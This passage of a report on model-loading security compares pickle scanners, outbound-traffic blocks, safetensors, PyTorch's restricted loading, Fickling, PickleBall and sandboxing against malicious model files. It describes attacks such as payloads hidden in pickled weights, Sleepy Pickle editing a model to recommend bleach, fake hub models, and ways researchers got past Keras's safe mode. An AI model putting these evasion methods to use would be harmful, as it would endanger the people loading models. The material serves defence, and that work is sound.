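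A company that loads a limited number of models has a much easier task than a hub. If it adopts 200 pickle models a year, a scanner with ModelScan's 4.9% false-alarm rate would flag about ten safe ones, which a reviewer could examine individually. A scanner with PickleScan's 28.7% rate would flag about 57. The reviewer still has to take each alert seriously after many false alarms, and the names of the flagged functions may not help much, because some dangerous functions have harmless-sounding names.

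JFrog defends lists of forbidden functions by arguing that strict lists of permitted functions cause false alarms, which slow development and encourage people to turn the controls off. Fickling's results support this argument, but the 133 functions that Liu and colleagues found are strong evidence that a forbidden list leaves wide gaps. JFrog, which sells a scanner, also recommends not relying on PickleScan alone.

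### Scanning compared with an egress block

A scanner and an egress block fail in different circumstances. A scanner prevents a payload from running if it flags the file and the user heeds the warning, but it gives no protection if it misses the file. An egress block lets every payload run, but it limits the payload's outbound traffic even when nobody has recognised the file as malicious.

| Attack | Scanning the file | Blocking outbound traffic |
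|---|---|---|
| Ransomware hidden in the weights | Prevents it if the scanner flags the pickle that starts it | Does not prevent the encryption |
| Sleepy Pickle | Prevents it if the scanner flags the pickle | Does not protect the model's users |
| nullifAI | Hugging Face's scanners missed it | A domain allowlist refuses the connection |
| Fake Qwen2 model | Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged it after three days | A domain allowlist refuses the connection |
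| Fake models that upload to Hugging Face, November 2026 | May flag the pickle, but a pickle scanner does not read the Python files | Works under isolation, but not if the rules permit the hub |

The earlier illustration of residual loss can include both controls. A scanner reduces every kind of harm by the same proportion, provided that the files it misses are no more harmful than the ones it catches. PickleScan caught 56% of the 41 malicious models, which would leave 44% of the expected loss. The block in the illustration left 41.5%. Together they would leave

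*0.44 × 41.5% ≈ 18%*

which is within the imagined organisation's limit of 25%, although neither control meets it alone.

This result would not hold against a determined attacker. Someone who tests a file against the common scanners before publishing it might reduce the scanners' detection rate to 10%. The scanner alone would then leave 90% of the loss, and the two controls together would leave about 37%.

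Scanners that run the model, such as ModelShield, must themselves be isolated, because any payload in the model runs during the scan. Ali and Case used virtual machines that contained no sensitive data.

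## Loading models without letting them run code

Loading a model without running any code that came with it avoids the need to recognise a payload, as a scanner must, or to contain one that is already running, as an egress block must. Trail of Bits consider avoiding pickle the best protection against pickle attacks. If no downloaded code can run, no payload can delete files, alter the model or contact a server, so the rules on outbound traffic matter much less. This approach works only if most models can do without code and the loaders reliably refuse to run it.

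### Safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickled weights. *CryptoTensors* (2025), which proposes a more secure format based on it, describes three parts: a short prefix, a header in JSON (a text format for structured data) and the weights themselves. A program loads the file like this:

1. It reads the prefix, which gives the length of the header.
2. It reads the header, which lists each block of weights with its name, number type, shape and position in the file.
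3. It copies each block into the matching part of a network that the library has already built.

Suppose the header describes a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, at two bytes each. The block must then be 2,000,000 bytes long, and the loader can reject the file if the listed positions give a different length. None of these steps looks up or calls a function named in the file, so an attacker has nowhere to put a command. The format has also been through independent security audits.

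The file contains only the weights and their labels. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* points out that this only shifts the problem of trust to the network's code, which has to come from outside the file. That code comes from a library such as Transformers if the design is common, but it may come from the same stranger who published the weights if the design is new.

Safetensors doesn't protect against bad weights either. An attacker could edit a model to recommend bleach for the flu, as in the Sleepy Pickle demonstration, and publish the result as safetensors. But ransomware hidden in the weights would stay inactive, because nothing in the file could extract and start it.

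Users also have to require the safetensors format, because Transformers falls back to a pickle file if the repository has no safetensors file. An attacker can trigger the fallback by leaving that file out. Calling `from_pretrained` with `use_safetensors=True` prevents this and would have stopped the fake Qwen2 model.

### PyTorch's restricted loading

PyTorch can load many pickled models safely with a setting called `weights_only`. The loader still reads the pickle's instructions, but it permits only the functions and classes needed to rebuild ordinary weights and a few basic types. If a harmful pickle refers to the function that runs system commands, the loader stops with an error before anything can call that function, because it is not on the permitted list.

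According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, this has been the default since version 2.6, unless the program supplies its own pickle module. When the default changed, mikaylagawarecki wrote in *BC-Breaking Change* that files containing only weights should load as before, files containing a whole model object would fail, and files with some other kinds of object would load only after the user added the missing functions to the list.

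The error message also includes a workaround, which is to load with `weights_only` set to `False`. According to the message, this will probably succeed, but users should do it only if they trust the source. Someone in a hurry may change the setting and ignore the warning.

Some libraries make this choice for the user. *PickleBall* gives the example of flair, a text-processing library that turns the restriction off because its models need functions outside PyTorch's list. Setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` overrides the library's choice, but flair's models then fail to load. The variable affects only PyTorch's loading function, so it doesn't protect users when a library calls Python's pickle module directly.

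The restricted mode has also had serious flaws. The first was CVE-2025-32434, the TAR flaw that the fake Qwen2 model could exploit. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Until version 2.6 fixed it, a malicious model could run code even if the user had turned the mode on to prevent that.

The second flaw, published in January 2026, lets a specially made file corrupt the program's memory during loading, which could let an attacker run code. It does not depend on a forbidden function. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates its severity 8.8 out of 10. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* gives 2.10.0 as the first fixed version of PyTorch and lists the packages in two Debian releases as still vulnerable. One of them, version 2.6.0, has the fix for the TAR flaw but not for this one.

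According to PyTorch, memory corruption may still be possible in this mode, and a file can still crash or overload the program. The restriction is still worth having because it stops the ordinary attacks that make up nearly all known cases. But a team that relies on it has to keep PyTorch up to date, and an egress block could limit the damage from the next flaw.

### Fickling's list of permitted functions

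Fickling can also enforce its list of permitted functions while a program loads a pickle. One line at the start of the program replaces Python's normal loader with a version that checks every import and raises an error if it is not on the list. Unlike PyTorch's setting, this covers other libraries that use the pickle module.

Trail of Bits built the list by examining the imports in 3,000 pickle files from the top Hugging Face repositories. It kept the imports that cannot run code, read or change parts of an object, obtain other Python objects, or start loading another pickle. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones.

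That result is much better than in independent tests of Fickling as a scanner, where it flagged at least 94% of clean models. Those tests probably used a different part of the program, with stricter rules. The company's test was also easier, because its clean files came from the same hub as the files used to build the list, and the company made the malicious files by adding payloads to clean ones.

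A list of permitted functions works only if the program checks it. NVD's *CVE-2026-14535*, published in July 2026, describes a fault in Fickling up to version 0.1.11. Two of its checks shared a record of the imports they had already reported. The first check added every import to the record, including the safe ones, so the second check, which used the list of permitted functions, skipped them all as duplicates. A pickle could then use any standard Python module missing from Fickling's separate list of forbidden ones, and Fickling would label the file "likely safe". The fault affected both Fickling's safety check and its own loading function. The entry does not mention the one-line protection.

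### PickleBall

PyTorch and Fickling each apply one list to every model, although different libraries need different functions. *PickleBall* (2025) proposes a separate list for each library. The tool works out from the library's source code what a normal model needs, so it never has to examine the model itself. It builds the list, or policy, in four steps:

1. The user names the library and the class of model to load. PickleBall puts that class in a queue.
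2. It takes a class from the queue. If the class has its own method for rebuilding objects from a pickle, PickleBall permits the function that this method names, and adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue.
3. Otherwise, PickleBall permits the class itself, and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
4. It repeats this until the queue is empty.

The policy distinguishes between the functions a pickle may import and the much smaller number it may call. For flair, it permits 1,186 imports but only 62 calls.

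PickleBall then replaces the normal pickle loader and enforces the policy. If a model imports something not on the list, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and continues loading. It raises a security error only if something later tries to use the placeholder. This lets a benign model load even when its file contains unneeded objects.

The researchers tested the tool on 336 models. The 252 benign ones were reasonably popular models from Hugging Face, made with 16 libraries. Of the 84 malicious ones, 82 came from earlier studies of Hugging Face, and the researchers built the other two to evade scanners.

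PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of the benign ones (79.8%). PyTorch's restricted mode also blocked every malicious model, but loaded only 157 benign ones (62.3%). Of the scanners in the comparison, ModelScan missed nine malicious models and ModelTracer missed 40.

| Library | Benign models | Loaded in PyTorch's restricted mode | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
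| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The 11 other libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

PickleBall's advantage comes entirely from four libraries whose models PyTorch's simpler mode always rejects. That mode did slightly better on the other 12 libraries, so a team that doesn't use those four would gain little from PickleBall.

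A user who tries to load one of the 51 refused models gets a security error. Of these, 44 are YOLO models, which refer to some components by inconsistent names. For instance, the policy might permit `yolov5.models.common.Conv` while the model uses `models.common.Conv`. Four others failed because they use training records that someone attached after creating the model, and one because it needs a class that the library keeps only for old files. The last two loaded correctly but then tried to open a second pickle that the policy did not cover.

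Most of these failures look fixable, since the models don't require anything dangerous. Until they are fixed, the user can review the missing functions and allow them manually, look for a safetensors version, or load the model in a sandbox. Switching to the ordinary loader is easier, but it removes the protection.

PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody designed those models to defeat it. Their payloads use functions such as `eval` and `system`, which no library in the test needs to rebuild a model. An attacker who studied a policy might find a harmful way to combine the functions it permits. The researchers know of no such attack but do not rule one out.

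Speed should not be an obstacle. Creating a policy took a median of 14 seconds on a laptop and needs repeating only when the library changes. Enforcing the policy added a median of 0.42 milliseconds to loading. Preparation is harder, because the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before PickleBall could analyse them.

### How many models still depend on pickle

*PickleBall* found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found pickles in 929 of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, or 9.3%, but they counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Publishers of new models seem to be abandoning pickle, while many older models that use it remain popular.

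A repository can also contain a pickle that users don't need to load. Repositories with pickles had about 2.1 billion downloads a month in the March 2025 count, and about 1.7 billion of those were from repositories that also offered safetensors. Some newer language models come with a pickle that only records the training settings, and users can do without it.

Even a model that exists only as a pickle may load in PyTorch's restricted mode. The PickleBall team checked 1,426 popular repositories of this kind and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one file that the mode would refuse. If the same share applied to all 4,553 pickle-only repositories in the count, the number that needed something more permissive would be

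*4,553 × 0.154 ≈ 700*

or about 4% of the 16,661 popular repositories. Most teams could therefore require safetensors or restricted loading and lose access to few models, unless they work with the affected libraries.

Many developers don't take such precautions, however. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 (22.1%) in use in at least one project. In the recurring patterns of code around these models, they found no sign that developers verified where a model came from or cleaned it before use. Developers often turned protections off or relied on permissive defaults. Many of the flagged models are probably harmless, since scanners often raise false alarms, so the study is better evidence of careless loading than of infections.

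### Data formats that can still run code

A model saved without pickle can still run code if the loader treats its data as instructions. Keras, another library for building models, describes a model in JSON and has a "safe mode" that is meant to prevent the file from running code. Skops, a library for sharing simpler statistical models, also uses JSON and asks the user to approve unfamiliar types. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports six previously unknown flaws in the two libraries, each of which let a model run any code the attacker chose.

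In the first Keras flaw, the JSON file should have named a layer of the network but instead named a Python function that starts other programs. Keras checked only that the name belonged to a function, then called it. Version 3.9 restricted imports to a short list of trusted modules, but the researchers got around this by using one of Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off. They also found that Keras ignored the safe mode setting without warning for models in an older file format. Version 3.11.3 corrected this.

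Google's security team at first declined to have that last flaw fixed, and told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers fixed it anyway. In Skops, the name the user approved could differ from the function the library then used. Version 0.12.0 fixed two such flaws.

These flaws affect formats that try to store a complete model, including its structure. Safetensors avoids them by storing less.

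### Code the user agrees to run

None of these loaders restricts the Python files that a user accepts with `trust_remote_code`. A repository can keep its weights in safetensors and put the payload in the code that builds the model. Few Hugging Face repositories contain custom model code, but nearly two-thirds of the ones with it are for text-generation models, so people who work with language models will encounter it more often than the overall share suggests.

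The code can also load pickle files, so a user who chose a model for its safetensors weights could still end up loading a pickle. Siddiq and colleagues searched such code with Semgrep, a program that finds risky patterns in source code. Its most common finding on Hugging Face was unsafe loading of stored objects, with 1,737 instances. Most of these are presumably careless programming rather than attacks. Scanners are little help here. Siddiq and colleagues ran four of them on the repositories, and none reported anything in the code that runs during loading.

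Reading the code is practical for a company that adopts only a few such models a year. In about 45,000 repositories on five hubs, the study identified 67,009 Python files that could run when a model loads, or about 1.5 per repository. A programmer could read every file and then pin the reviewed version, though a skilled attacker might still hide something from the reviewer.

### Sandboxing a model that must run code

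If a model can't work without its own code, the remaining option is to limit what the code can reach. A sandbox does this by running the model in a separate environment with as little access as possible. A careful setup works like this:

1. Another machine downloads the pinned files, so the sandbox never has to contact the hub.
2. The team starts the sandbox under an account with few rights. It gets a read-only copy of the model, a small temporary disk, and limits on memory and running time.
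3. The sandbox receives no passwords, access keys or cloud identity, and can't see the user's own files.
4. The team blocks all outbound connections, including DNS lookups and connections to other internal machines.
5. The main application sends requests to the model and receives text or numbers in reply.
6. The team deletes the sandbox when the work is finished.

The environment can be a separate process, a container or a virtual machine. Processes and containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a payload that exploits a flaw in the kernel can escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape considerably harder, but it takes more memory and can complicate access to graphics processors.

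Deleting credential files may not remove every credential, because on many cloud machines any program can request the machine's access keys from a local address. A firewall at the edge of the network can't block that request, so the team should give the machine no cloud identity or block the address on the machine itself.

The return channel also needs care because Python's standard tools for passing objects between processes use pickle. A compromised model could escape by sending a harmful pickle back to the main application. Exchanging only plain text or JSON prevents this.

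A team can also use a sandbox just once, to load the pickle and save its weights as safetensors, and then delete the sandbox. The new file can't carry the payload, although the payload could have altered the weights before they were saved. This method works only if a trusted library can build the neural network.

### How much of the protection comes from the egress block

Besides blocking egress, the sandbox in step 4 has limits on files, memory and running time, which reduce local damage that the block does not prevent. It also contains no credentials, which reduces both theft and internal spread.

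We can separate these contributions using the earlier illustration of residual loss. Suppose that everything in the sandbox except the egress block prevents 80% of the loss from theft, 90% from local damage and 60% from internal spread, and that the block prevents the same share of each remaining loss as before. These figures are illustrative.

| Kind of harm | No controls | Egress block only | Rest of the sandbox only | Both |
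|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of data and credentials | 60% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Local damage | 25% | 25.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Spread to other internal machines | 15% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Total loss that remains | 100% | 41.5% | 20.5% | 7.9% |

In this example, the rest of the sandbox prevents more loss than the block does. It is enough by itself for an organisation that accepts 25%, but one that accepts only 10% also needs the block.

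The balance changes if the model has to process valuable data. A sandbox can keep a payload away from the company's files, but not from the customer records that the model receives as input. If the rest of the sandbox then prevented only 30% of the loss from theft, the total without the block would be

*42.0% + 2.5% + 6.0% = 50.5%*

and adding the block would reduce it to 10.9%. The block is therefore least important when a team tries out a stranger's model on dummy data, and most important when the model handles real records.
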